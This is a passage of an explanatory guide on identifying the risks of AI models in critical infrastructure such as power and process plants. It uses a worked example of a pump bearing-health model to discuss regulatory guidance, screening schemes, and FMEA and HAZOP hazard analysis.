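# Identifying the Risks of AI in Critical Infrastructure Before It Is Deployed

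## What an AI risk assessment in a plant has to find out

Critical infrastructure means the facilities and networks that supply a society with electricity, water, fuel and similar necessities. The companies that run them have long used statistical models. They now also install artificial intelligence (AI) models that learn from data and can forecast demand, analyze inspection images or detect when a machine is wearing out. According to *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), guidance from Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, AI in that sector moved within a year from early pilots to increasing operational use. In nuclear power, most proposed applications were still pilots in September 2025, according to *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*, a technical report published that month by the International Atomic Energy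 Agency (IAEA).

Before an AI system has any influence on a plant, an assessor has to work out how it could cause harm. This means finding the weaknesses that could make the AI's output wrong, finding out how the AI behaves when something exposes them, and tracing what a wrong output would do to the plant, since the same error can be trivial in one plant and dangerous in another. The assessor studies the AI component, which is the trained model and the software that feeds it data and passes on its output. Ofgem advises companies to treat AI from the outset as one component of a larger system, because the equipment and people around it do much to contain its errors.

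### Where AI sits in a plant

Operational technology (OT) is the computers, controllers and sensors that monitor and run physical equipment, so an error in OT can have physical effects, such as opening a valve. Engineers commonly sort the devices in a plant by the Purdue model, whose levels run from the machinery up to the company's business networks. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight partner agencies, sorts current and potential uses of AI by these levels.

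| Purdue level | What sits there | AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as valves and motors | Mainly a source of data for training models and spotting deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Programmable logic controllers, remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: local supervisory | Control systems and operator screens for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
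| 3: site-wide supervisory | Historians (databases of past readings), production management systems | Predictive maintenance, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Large language models and AI agents for workflow, joint analysis of OT and IT data |

Predictive models are the main type of AI used at Levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which generate text in answer to a prompt, are mostly used at Levels 4 and 5, where they may process data that the company has exported from the OT network. CISA and its partners advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

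A system's level on the ladder gives some idea of how quickly an error can reach a machine, but it is not a measure of danger. Errors at higher levels can also reach a machine, though more slowly, as an invented example shows.

### The cooling-water pumps

A process plant needs a steady flow of cooling water, supplied by a duty pump with a second pump on standby. The pump shafts turn in bearings, and a worn bearing usually vibrates differently from a sound one before it seizes. Sensors at Level 0 measure the vibration, and a historian at Level 3 stores the readings. A machine-learning model uses them to score the health of the bearings and advises the maintenance team when to service them. The model cannot start or stop any equipment. Technicians also take their own vibration readings at the pumps once a month. If the process gets too hot, a high-temperature trip shuts it down without any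 input from the AI.

Engineers call this use of AI predictive maintenance, which means servicing equipment when its measured condition suggests a coming failure, instead of at fixed intervals. In this example, loss of cooling is a hazard, a state of the plant that can lead to harm. The trip performs a safety function, an action that brings the plant to a safe state or keeps it there. A safeguard is any equipment, software check or human action that can stop an AI error from causing harm. The trip, the standby pump and the monthly round might all be safeguards, but a bearing can deteriorate between two rounds, and one batch of bad grease can ruin both pumps. Losing both pumps this way would be a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several items that people had counted as independent.

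The bearing model supports maintenance, which *AI and Operational Boundaries* (Bye, 2026), a conference paper from the Halden nuclear research project in Norway, places outside the control loop. The paper defines the loop as the functions, including operators, that directly influence the state of the plant in real time. In maintenance, the users are typically system engineers, who have more time than control-room operators to think about the AI's advice. But the paper warns that maintenance can leave latent failures, which are faults that go unnoticed until somebody needs the equipment. Advice at Level 3 affects the machine at Level 0 through the maintenance that technicians do or fail to do.

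The bearing model can be wrong in two ways. A missed detection (a false negative) is a real fault that the AI does not report, or reports too late for anyone to act on. A warning on Monday about a bearing that will seize on Tuesday is a missed detection if the spare takes a week to arrive. A false alarm (a false positive) is a report of a fault where there is none. False alarms cost money and also create risk, because the plant depends on the standby pump alone while technicians open up a healthy duty pump, and the technicians may introduce a fault. CISA points out that alarm errors also distract operators and can lead to further mistakes.

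Assessors easily overlook the risk that an AI will miss a failure. The CISA guidance includes a fictional assessment of a maintenance AI meant to detect failures in an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists is that the company might replace equipment prematurely. Its measures of success are a 25% cut in downtime, a 15% cut in maintenance costs and a 10% gain in equipment effectiveness. An AI could meet all of these and still miss the one failure that injures somebody, because a rare event barely changes an average. The guidance does warn elsewhere that operators who rely on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, but the example leaves this risk out, and people tend to copy examples.

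### Learned behaviour and specified behaviour

The pump example contains two different kinds of automation. An engineer can state what the trip must do in one sentence: shut the process down above a set temperature. People know the correct response to every reading in advance, so a tester can check whether the device gives it.

The bearing model has no such sentence. Its developers might collect past vibration records, label each as coming from a healthy or a failing bearing, and run a training procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers until its scores match the labels. This is supervised learning. (With unlabelled records, developers can instead train a model to flag departures from the usual pattern.) The finished rule consists of numbers set by the training procedure rather than written by a person.

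Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for the British nuclear regulator, explains why this matters for safety. Companies turn to AI for tasks where the right answer depends on judgement, or where nobody knows it exactly. If engineers could specify the correct output for every possible input, they could probably write an ordinary program instead. So a complete specification often does not exist, and without one nobody can draw up a complete list of failures. The training data serves as a substitute specification. If the pump records contain no bearing that failed through, say, electrical damage, the model's score for such a bearing is an extrapolation.

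A risk assessment has to establish the AI's operating range, meaning the conditions and inputs for which developers built and tested it. The IAEA expects data-driven methods to perform worse the further their inputs are from the training data. Inputs can move away from that data suddenly, for example when a plant fits a new pump, or gradually, which engineers call drift.

AI also changes how software is tested and repaired. If a trip that runs on ordinary software works at 80 degrees and at 90, a tester can reasonably assume that it works at 85. Adelard cautions that a learned model's output is often too irregular for that assumption, so good results on two inputs prove little about a third between them. Repair is harder too. A programmer can fix an error in ordinary software by correcting the faulty instruction, but the developers of a learned model have to alter the data or the training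 method, which can shift the model's behaviour on every input, including those it used to get right. Adelard considers it infeasible at present to predict the effect of such a change for all but the simplest models, so even a small fix can require a complete retest.

Large conventional programs can also be impossible to test or explain fully, although Ofgem distinguishes AI systems from others on the grounds that they "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained". *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), a briefing from a working group of control-system suppliers that the International Society of Automation helped to set up, describes the digital upgrades of nuclear plants in the 1990s. Engineers found that the code meant to replace analogue circuits was too large for formal methods, the mathematical techniques for proving that a program does what its specification requires. For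 certain very high-impact systems, they later wrapped the digital device in simple logic that they could test fully, which was a partial remedy. The bearing model adds a newer difficulty, because its testers have no full specification to verify it against.

The suppliers in that working group want to draw a "bright line" at determinism. A deterministic model always returns the same output for the same input, and much machine learning can meet this condition. Generative AI usually does not, partly because its engineers build in randomness. The group would keep generative AI out of autonomous control wherever the consequences are high, and accept it where a human makes the final decision. Determinism is worth having because it lets an investigator replay an incident exactly, but it does not guarantee correctness. If a deterministic bearing model scores a worn bearing as healthy, it will do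 so every time it receives the same readings.

### Vulnerability, behaviour and consequence

Suppose a technician replaces a broken vibration sensor with a newer type that reports on a different scale, and nobody updates the conversion in the software. The model now receives readings at half their true size. It scores a worn bearing as healthy, so nobody orders a service. The bearing seizes and the duty pump stops.

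The uncorrected conversion is a vulnerability, a weakness in data, software, model, connections or organisation that can make the AI's output wrong. How the model responds to shrunken readings is a behaviour attribute, a property of how the AI acts that people can describe and test. The lost pump is a consequence, a result of the AI's error in the plant. Consequences range from lost output to injury or a release of dangerous material.

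An assessor needs all three, because none of them can replace another. Knowing that the readings might arrive at half size does not show whether the score will change, because the model may rely on the shape of the vibration pattern and ignore its strength. Only testing the model's behaviour can show that. But a tester who has not first looked for weaknesses, and uses only clean historical data, will never try half-size readings, and the model will pass. An assessor who has studied the weakness and the behaviour, but not the plant, cannot tell whether the error would lead to an afternoon's repair or a loss of cooling for the whole process.

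The IAEA report is the published source closest to this three-part division. It lists vulnerabilities, behaviour attributes, consequences of failure and the AI's response to vulnerabilities. It groups the first two under the question "What could go wrong?" and gives the example of a maintenance AI that misses a critical equipment failure. The last item includes whether the AI detects its own decline, alerts operators or switches to a safe mode. People can also describe and test these responses, so they fit under behaviour, and the three-part division is convenient but not official. The IAEA presents its guidance as expert opinion, without a consensus of member states, and leaves the safety and security of AI to a separate publication.

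If Adelard is right that eliminating every error from an AI component is effectively impossible, no assessor can show that a learned model has no vulnerabilities. The IAEA therefore asks for too much when it calls for a demonstration that "vulnerabilities are absent" as well as that behaviour attributes are met. An assessor can search hard for errors, report what the search covered, and ask whether the plant could withstand any errors the search missed. This is a reason to study the consequences of errors even when the tests have gone well. It also fits Adelard's recommendation to consider the entire system before focusing hazard analysis on the AI.

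### Threats and likelihoods

Security specialists have long broken risk down into threat, vulnerability and consequence, and *AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* applies this breakdown to AI. A threat is whoever or whatever might exploit a weakness. For the pumps, that could be an intruder who feeds the model an adversarial input, one deliberately altered to produce a wrong output. But the technician with the new sensor meant no harm and the bearing still seizes, so an assessment that begins with a list of adversaries may miss him. In the ordering used here, an attacker is one of several things that can expose a vulnerability, alongside wear, error and change.

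The security scheme does not assess behaviour separately, and for conventional equipment it hardly needs to. Somebody who knows the trip's specification and that its sensor reads ten degrees low can work out on paper that it will act ten degrees late. Nobody can deduce the bearing model's behaviour this way, so somebody has to run the model and observe what it does.

The nuclear industry starts from another set of questions. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, defined risk as a "set of triplets". Each triplet holds a scenario S, its likelihood L and its consequences X, so that the risk of a plant is the whole collection:

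R = {(S₁, L₁, X₁), (S₂, L₂, X₂), …}

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts the same idea as three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? For the pumps, a single missed detection leads to several triplets. In one scenario, the standby pump starts and the plant loses some maintenance hours. In another, the standby pump fails, the temperature rises and the trip shuts the process down. In a third, much less likely scenario, the trip fails as well.

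Vulnerability and behaviour describe the early part of a scenario, and consequence matches the last term. None of the three questions covers likelihood, so answering them does not measure risk until somebody estimates how probable each scenario is.

That estimate is difficult to make for a learned model. Bye holds that the triplet remains valid for AI, and uses the example of a machine-learning controller for the level of a tank. Bye suggests that engineers can answer the first two questions by restricting the controller's inputs and outputs, then testing it for its intended use. Back-up safety systems address the third. Adelard is far less hopeful about testing, but is considering inputs such as images and video, which no test set can cover. They disagree largely because these input spaces differ in size. A vibration record with thousands of values is closer in size to an image than to a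 tank level.

Testing cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Bye notes that AI engineers speak of correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control needs failure rates of around one in a million. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, a tester would need about three million independent trials without a failure, and no plant has records of three million worn bearings. Ofgem therefore expects the broader system, not just the AI component, to provide much of the overall reliability. For the pumps, any credible estimate of the likelihood of serious harm will depend largely on how well the standby pump, the monthly round and the trip work.

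## Describing the AI's task and deciding how closely to examine it

The first working step is to write down what the AI component will do in this particular plant. The later steps depend on that description, because an assessor cannot check an input for faults if it hasn't been listed. The description also helps the assessor decide how much work to do. A model that sorts maintenance invoices does not need months of testing, and engineers use a quick first sorting, called screening, to separate such models from those that do.

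### What to write down

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (CNSC, ONR and NRC) offer a starting list in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). They suggest describing the capability the AI should provide, the functions it will take over from people, any new roles it creates, how people will interact with it, and whether they can intervene. The assessor of a plant also needs to record where the inputs come from, the operating range, the routine that the AI replaces and what may change after installation. If the pump plant used to replace its bearings once a year, the entries for the bearing model might look like this:

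| Item | Entry for the bearing model |
|---|---|
| Decision it informs | Whether to service a pump's bearings now or leave them running |
| Inputs and their sources | Vibration readings from sensors on both pumps, taken from the historian |
| Operating range | These two pumps, at the speeds and loads in the training records, with the same type of sensor |
| Who acts, and how fast | A maintenance planner who reads the scores each weekday; a spare takes a week to arrive |
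| Routine it replaces | Yearly bearing replacement, whatever the bearing's condition |
| What may change later | Sensors, pumps, grease, production schedule, retraining, software updates, staffing |

The wording of the decision should cover what happens when the model gives no warning. "Warns of worn bearings" would also be true, and more flattering, but it omits that technicians leave a bearing alone if there is no warning. Under the old routine, they would have replaced it within the year. Yearly replacement was a crude protection against bearing failure, and the plant gives it up when it starts to rely on the model.

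The time available determines whether anyone can check the AI's output before acting on it. The planner can send a technician to take a second reading and lose only a day, but an operator with thirty seconds to respond to a recommendation has no time to do that.

Adelard recommends that the operating range specify how often each kind of input occurs, as well as the outer limits, because a model usually performs best on the conditions most common in its training data. Suppose the duty pump ran at full speed for 95% of the training period. Half speed is then within the limits but rare in the training data. A new production schedule that runs the pump mostly at half speed could make the model less accurate even though every reading stays within the limits.

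The entry should also name the specific equipment, such as "two cooling-water pumps" rather than "rotating machinery", because a system that works in one setting may not work in another. The three regulators describe an image-recognition system that monitors an auxiliary building for fire, which a company might be tempted to reuse in a room full of safety equipment. That room may differ in ways the original developers never considered. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), would allow a system to be used only in the environments and contexts where it has been validated.

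Before installation, the company should decide how it will handle later changes. Adelard counts the replacement of ordinary parts, such as sensors, among these changes, and says the company should also decide which tests and analyses it will repeat afterwards. Retraining can restore a model's accuracy after the plant has changed, but the CNSC, ONR and NRC warn that it can also introduce new biases or overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its training examples and does worse on new ones. Adelard would allow models that keep learning while in use only where the plant could tolerate anything they might end up doing.

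### Where to draw the boundary

The assessor has to decide how much of the plant to include in the description. A boundary around the software alone would contain the bearing model, the program that fetches its readings and the screen that displays its scores. In the earlier example of the replacement sensor that reported vibration at half its true size, nothing inside this boundary broke. The program fetched the numbers correctly, the model scored them as it had been trained to, and the screen displayed the score. The cause, a technician's work on the sensor, and the result, a seized pump, were both outside the boundary.

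A narrow boundary also leaves out the safeguards (the trip, the standby pump and the monthly round). The assessor would then have to require the model alone to be more reliable than anyone can demonstrate.

Adelard wants companies to describe the "AI-modulated" system, a term it prefers to the more common "AI-enabled" because "enabled" presupposes a benefit. The system includes the sensors, the connected computers, the people who enter data and the people who use the output. It also includes work done long before installation, such as choosing the training data, and any outside supplier of a pre-trained model or cloud service. The description should trace how information and decisions pass between these parts and identify places where two of them could interpret the same thing differently. For example, a developer might use a bearing score of 0.7 to mean a 70% probability that the bearing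 is healthy, while a planner might take it to mean that 70% of the bearing's life remains.

The analysis still needs a boundary. A workable rule is to trace every input back to the instrument or person that produced it, and every output forward to the people and equipment that could act on it, then to any safety function that would have to respond if they acted wrongly.

The three regulators use "system boundary" in another sense, to mean engineered limits on what the AI can receive and send, which conventional equipment can enforce. The record should include both the boundary of the study, which should be wide, and the limits on the AI, which should be narrow. For example, ordinary network equipment could restrict the bearing model to reading from the historian and writing a score to the planner's screen. This limits what the model can do directly, but not what the planner does after reading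 the score.

### Screening by consequence and autonomy

The CNSC, ONR and NRC propose a chart with four regions for screening. The vertical axis shows how significant an AI failure would be, and the horizontal axis shows how autonomous the AI is, from helping people decide to making decisions itself, either under supervision or with little human intervention.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI decides or acts |
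|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region 3: people can check the output before acting, and need a robust process for doing so | Region 4: people may not be able to check in time, so the AI must work properly or sturdier systems must contain its failures |
| **Failure has little or no such effect** | Region 1: the company may have more freedom in how it uses the AI | Region 2: the company must keep the model maintained and control changes, with less time to step in |

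The regulators' examples for region 3 are systems that help engineers design or maintain safety equipment. For region 4, they mention control and protection algorithms that AI has optimised. The chart does not quantify risk, and the regulators state that their paper is neither a requirement nor official guidance. The NRC is now working with French and German partners on a follow-up, but it covers language-processing tools for regulators' own oversight work, so it is unlikely to define the regions more precisely.

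The bearing model belongs on the left of the chart because a person decides whether to service the pump. Its vertical position is harder to judge. The trip, not the cooling pumps, performs the safety function, which suggests region 1. But the regulators use a case of reduced turbine maintenance to warn that an AI in the lower half can still make protection systems act more often. If the same pumps also cooled emergency equipment, the model would move to region 3 with no change to its software.

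Any placing at this stage is provisional, because the vertical axis depends on the consequences of failure, which the assessor has not yet worked out. The placing also depends on how much credit the assessor gives the safeguards. An assessor who assumes that the standby pump and the trip will always work can put almost anything in the lower half. It is safer to place the AI as though unchecked safeguards were absent, and to lower it once somebody has checked them. On that basis the bearing model starts in region 3. The model also scores both pumps, so one error could hide wear in the duty pump and its standby at the same time. The regulators raise the same concern about one AI system installed at several reactors.

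### Levels of autonomy

Adelard divides the autonomy axis more finely, into four levels:

- **Information:** the AI presents facts or insight, and people interpret them.
- **Advice:** the AI suggests actions, which people review and must actively accept.
- **Limited control:** the AI takes simple actions within a narrow scope, such as moving one actuator, while an operator can veto them.
- **Full autonomy:** the AI plans complex sequences of actions across several connected systems, probably with little oversight.

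Adelard counts predictive maintenance as advice, so the bearing model falls into that category. Advice is harder to check than information. A planner can compare a displayed vibration reading with the reading at the pump, but cannot easily work out why the model recommends waiting another month.

The level depends on both the model and how the company uses it. If the plant connects the scores to scheduling software that automatically postpones services whenever a score is good, the system moves from advice to something close to limited control, even though the model hasn't changed. An assessor who classified the system from the developer's documents alone would miss this change.

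Another problem with the definition of advice is that it relies on a person reviewing and accepting each suggestion, but the model makes no suggestion when it misses a worn bearing. The review therefore protects against false alarms but does much less against missed detections, unless the planner also examines the scores that indicate healthy equipment.

*Automation criterion for Small Modular Reactors* (Mascherona, Puisa and colleagues, 2025) uses a different scale, with five levels for the control of nuclear processes and decision support at Level 2. At Level 5 the machine controls the process alone and people keep only strategic decisions, such as those about maintenance, which is what the bearing model advises on. A plant could depend on poor advice about its bearings at any level of control-room automation, so a scale for process control is of little use in screening a maintenance tool.

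### Usage levels and technology classes

Functional safety is the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems, such as trips, working correctly. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report on AI in this field, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The report gives an example classification with two axes. One axis, the usage level, describes how the AI relates to a safety function.

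| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system, where it can make automated decisions |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system without making automated decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system whose resulting function can make automated decisions |
| B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system whose resulting function cannot |
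| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly |
| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because of segregation and control of its behaviour |

The technology class describes how fully existing functional safety standards cover the AI. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology entirely under those standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, no known set of methods reduces the risk enough.

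The bearing model fits Level C almost exactly. The report's example for that level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act (its demand rate). If the model misses a worn bearing and the standby pump also fails, the trip has to act. Separating the networks would not bring the model down to Level D, because the model would still affect the condition of the pumps, and therefore how often the trip has to act.

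The class depends on how the developers built the model. If it combines a few vibration measurements in a simple formula that engineers can inspect and verify, it may qualify as Class I. TR 5469 considers deep learning models more likely to be Class II or III. The class matters at Level C because a Class III model has no accepted route there. At Level D, existing risk-reduction concepts apply to every class. The scheme also allows learning in service only at Level D, so a bearing model that updated itself from new readings would not fit Level C.

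In *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, published by KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardization, André Steimers and Thomas Bömer criticised a draft of the scheme. Steimers and Bömer, researchers at a German institute for occupational safety, objected that the usage levels ignore the actual risk from the whole system and its application. A bearing model would be Level C in both a brewery and a chlorine works. They also objected that the classes depend on compliance with standards that had not yet dealt with AI, and ignore the technology's own features. The published version describes such features, including transparency and the complexity of the environment, as highly relevant to classification, but it still defines the classes by what the standards can handle. The first objection seems the more serious for screening, because an assessor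 who used only this scheme would have no reason to spend more effort on the chlorine works.

A successor to TR 5469 is in preparation, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, which BSI, the British standards body, describes as having the same scope. Its first part will set requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN's project entry *Artificial intelligence*. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, will give examples of application and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. BSI's catalogue still lists TR 5469, published in 2024, as current. Assessors should check whether the new series has been published before they cite TR 5469's classes.

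### Where the schemes disagree

| Scheme | What decides the placing | Place of the bearing model | What would move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-region chart | Significance of failure, and autonomy | Region 3, or region 1 once someone has verified the safeguards | A more dangerous plant, or more autonomy |
| Adelard's levels | Who acts on the output | Advice | Software that acts on the score by itself |
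| TR 5469 | Relation to a safety function, and coverage by standards | Level C; Class I, II or III | A simpler model, or proof that it cannot affect the trip |
| Mascherona and colleagues | Who controls the process | Level 2, if anywhere | Direct control of the pumps |

The same model can rank low on one scheme and have no accepted justification under another. The bearing model falls under "advice", the second-lowest of Adelard's four levels. But if it is a Class III neural network, TR 5469 provides no accepted way to use it at Level C. The results differ because autonomy, consequence and the state of the standards are separate properties.

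The assessor should use the strictest placement, not an average, until evidence justifies a lower one. An unnecessary examination takes time, but wrongly skipping one can leave a dangerous error undiscovered. The bearing model should therefore get a full examination. For the invoice sorter, the assessor can stop at screening and briefly note the reason.

### "It only advises"

The bearing model may be safety-related even though it only gives advice and a person makes every decision. Adelard accepts that some AI is independent of a plant's safety functions, and suggests log analysis as a possible example. But it calls for a very careful demonstration of that independence, because people who can affect safety may act on what the AI tells them. The demonstration also depends on identifying everything the AI could do.

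For the claim to hold, the team would have to show that no output of the model, including a healthy score or a missing score, changes what people do to equipment that safety depends on or how often a safety function must act. The company would also have to continue the routines that protected the plant before the AI was installed, and make sure all these conditions still hold as staff and software change.

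The argument fails for the bearing model because the model is meant to change when technicians service the pumps. The argument has the same weakness in general, since advice that never changes what anyone does has no value. A company that claims savings from fewer bearing changes in its business case cannot also claim in its safety file that the model has no effect on the bearings.

The separation also tends to weaken with use. Adelard notes that people come to over-rely on AI when it has done well on easy cases, or when they assume it has considered everything they know. Companies may also buy AI so that less experienced staff can do the job, and those staff are less able to notice bad advice. If the model at the pump plant misses no faults for two years, a manager might reasonably ask why technicians still check vibration by hand every month. If the manager cancels those checks, the model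 becomes the only regular check on the bearings, although it still only advises. The assessor has to test separately whether a person would catch an error.

The claim does hold under some arrangements. During a trial, the model could score the bearings while the yearly replacements continue and nobody in maintenance sees the scores, so it could not affect the pumps. A less restrictive arrangement would keep the yearly replacements and let the model bring a service forward but never postpone one. A missed detection would then leave the plant roughly where it was before the AI, provided that technicians do not become less careful. False alarms would still lead them to open healthy pumps, so this arrangement reduces the safety question without removing it, and it gives up most of the savings.

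### Whether something simpler would do

Before spending money on testing, people can also use the task description to decide whether the task needs AI. The CNSC, ONR and NRC point out that engineering standards call for the most appropriate technology, kept as simple as possible so that engineers can analyse its failures and few unknown failures remain. On this view, AI may needlessly complicate a straightforward system. The IET adds that the extra complexity can harm a system's integrity, especially when people later modify it.

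The obvious alternative to the bearing model is a fixed alarm that sounds when vibration exceeds a set limit. Like the trip, it is easy to specify and test. The choice between them depends on how much warning each gives. If the alarm reliably sounds ten days before a bearing seizes and a spare takes a week to arrive, the plant has little reason to install a learned model. If the alarm gives only two days and the model gives three weeks, the model leaves enough time to get a spare and the alarm does not. Keeping more spares in stock might be simpler than using either.

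Adelard expects companies to make this comparison even when nothing the AI does could cause harm. British law requires them to reduce risks to as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A company might show that every output the AI can produce is safe, but Adelard observes that a random number generator with the same limits on its output would pass that test too. The company still has to explain why the AI is preferable to a conventional device.

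The three regulators note that AI can analyse far more data than conventional methods and can do work that until recently only people could do. They describe operators who handle hazardous material in a glove box, a sealed enclosure with gloves built into its wall. An AI system that took over this work might in principle damage the enclosure. If that risk is negligible compared with the radiation dose the operators would avoid, the AI may be the safer choice, although its designers should still plan how to recover from a failure. The AI should be compared with the existing practice, which has its own risks. For example, replacing a pump's bearings every year means opening the pump even when nothing is wrong with it.

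The tasks that most need AI are also the hardest to verify, because they lack a full specification. The regulators suggest using the simplest possible technology alongside the AI to stop its unknown failures from causing harm. The pump plant could install the model for early warning and keep the fixed alarm for bearings that the model misses. The alarm would need its own sensor, or at least its own conversion of the readings. Otherwise, the half-size readings that caused the model's error would also keep the alarm from sounding.

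## Choosing and running a hazard analysis

A hazard analysis is an organised search for the ways a system could lead to harm. For a system that needs a full examination, such as the bearing model, an assessor can choose among several established methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team starts from each component and works out what would happen if it failed. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), the team looks at what passes between components and asks how it could differ from what the designers intended. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team starts from the losses the company wants to prevent and works back to the decisions that could cause them. All three methods work best when somebody can say what each part should do, which is difficult for a learned model.

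### Four phases, and who takes part

Adelard divides the analysis of a system that contains AI into four phases:

1. **Scoping.** The team sets the boundary of the study and reads up on known problems with similar systems.
2. **Modelling.** The team draws the system from several viewpoints.
3. **Hazard identification.** The team uses guidewords or another structured method to challenge the assumptions, interactions and information flows in those drawings.
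4. **Risk acceptance and ongoing monitoring.** The team reviews the risks, judges whether the search covered enough, and decides what should trigger a new analysis.

The modelling phase needs several drawings because each one leaves something out. For the pumps, a software diagram would show the historian and the model. A supply-chain diagram would show that one company supplies the grease for both pumps. A description of the planner's working week would show that nobody looks at the scores between Friday afternoon and Monday morning.

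The IET recommends including a data scientist, who may recognise failure modes that the others don't know about. But analysing a fault like the half-size vibration readings also takes other people's knowledge. A technician knows that replacement sensors sometimes use a different scale, and a control engineer knows where the software converts the readings. The data scientist can say whether the model relies on the strength of the vibration or only on its pattern, and a process engineer knows what happens if the pump stops. The team also needs the maintenance planner, because the official procedure may not describe how the planner uses the scores. Someone who knows the method and did not build the model should lead the meetings. If the company bought the model, the supplier should send somebody who can answer questions about its training data.

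### FMEA: starting from components

In an FMEA, the team lists the components and the ways each one could fail, which engineers call failure modes. For each failure mode, the team records the effect on the plant and how anyone would notice. Part of the table for the pumps might look like this:

| Component | Failure mode | Effect on the plant | How someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibration sensor | Sends no signal | The model has nothing new to score, so wear goes unreported | A gap in the historian |
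| Historian | Repeats the last reading | Scores stay healthy while the bearing wears | Identical readings hour after hour |
| Bearing model | Scores a worn bearing as healthy | Technicians leave the bearing alone and the duty pump seizes | The monthly round, if the wear has begun by then |
| Bearing model | Scores a healthy bearing as worn | The plant depends on the standby pump while technicians open a sound one | Technicians find nothing wrong |
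| Planner's screen | Swaps the two pumps' scores | Technicians service the sound pump and leave the worn one running | Technicians find nothing wrong |

The cases in the last two rows look the same to the technicians. If they open a pump, find a good bearing and report a false alarm, they may leave a failing bearing in the other pump. Checking the second pump after every false alarm would be a simple safeguard.

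Many companies score each row for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to deal with first. This can rank a potentially fatal failure below a moderate one. On scales of 1 to 5, a very unlikely failure that could kill somebody without warning scores 5 × 1 × 5 = 25, while a moderate problem scores 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. For a learned model, the likelihood score is also little more than a guess until test results are available, so it is safer to rank the model's rows by severity until then.

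FMEA suits the hardware around the model, because sensors and network equipment tend to fail in familiar ways. The FMEA rows for the model itself are less informative. "Scores a worn bearing as healthy" describes a wrong output, but that output may result from the model's training rather than from a broken part.

The IET gives examples of deep learning failure modes that can help a team divide this row. The model may receive a faulty input or one outside its training data. It may be biased because it gives too much weight to a condition that was common in that data. It may also lack robustness and perform badly when it meets unexpected inputs or interference. Each failure mode would need a different test.

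FMEA can also miss problems in which no component fails. The replacement sensor and the conversion software both work, and a table with one row per component has no obvious place to record a mismatch between them.

### HAZOP: starting from flows

Chemical engineers developed HAZOP for the flow of materials through pipes and vessels, but a team can also apply it to data. The team first writes down the intent, which is what should happen in one part of the system. It then applies each guideword to the intent to suggest deviations, and looks for the causes and results of each deviation. The IET's guidewords are "none", "too much", "too little", "too early", "too late", "as well as", "part of", "opposite" and "other than".

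For the bearing model, the intent of one flow could be that the historian delivers every vibration reading to the model within an hour, with the correct value and pump name.

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible cause | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No readings arrive | Network fault | The last score stays on the screen and looks current |
| Too much | Readings exceed the true vibration | Wrong conversion factor | False alarm |
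| Too little | Readings are half their true size | Replacement sensor with a different scale | Missed detection |
| Too late | Readings arrive three days late | Backlog in the historian | The warning leaves too little time to get a spare |
| As well as | Readings include another machine's vibration | New compressor beside the pump | False alarm, or a hidden fault |
| Part of | Readings arrive only when the pump runs at full speed | Somebody changed the historian's settings to save space | The model misses wear that shows at lower speeds |
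| Other than | The standby pump's readings arrive under the duty pump's name | Swapped cables | Technicians open the wrong pump |

The team would then do the same for the flow from the model to the planner. Using "opposite", they might find that the planner could read a high score as severe wear when the developer meant good health.

The wording of the intent affects what the team finds. If the intent were only "the historian delivers the readings," nobody would have a clear reason to ask about the size of the readings.

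A team using HAZOP can easily find the half-size readings, because "too little" applies to a reading as naturally as to the flow in a pipe. HAZOP is less useful when the model receives correct readings and still gives the wrong answer. Suppose electrical damage produces a vibration pattern that the training records do not contain. The readings arrive on time, in full and under the right name, so the guidewords reveal no problem with them. Applying "too little" to the score suggests that the model might report less wear than there is, but the team still doesn't know which kinds of wear it would underreport.

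### Guidewords for AI

Adelard recommends guidewords for this kind of analysis but acknowledges that the ones for AI still need work. One of the research topics it lists is a broad collection of AI "pathologies" (unwanted behaviours such as hallucination and drift), with guidewords to help teams look for them. For now, a team that follows Adelard's four phases has to supply part of the method itself.

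Adelard separates a pathology from its causes, such as gaps in the training data, and from its symptoms, which are observable signs. Some pathologies have no visible symptoms. A plausible but wrong bearing score looks like a correct one, so the team can't assume that the planner will notice the error. The relevant pathologies also depend on the type of model. Adelard notes that a classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, does not hallucinate but can be consistently wrong because it relies on the wrong features.

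Until a tested set of prompts exists, a team can turn published lists into questions. The first four prompts in the table below come from the IET's list of failure events specific to AI and data science, and the last comes from Adelard's discussion of how people use AI.

| Prompt | Question about the bearing model |
|---|---|
| Inaccurate prediction | Which kinds of wear look most like normal running to the model? |
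| Distribution shift | How do the pumps differ now from when the company collected the training records? |
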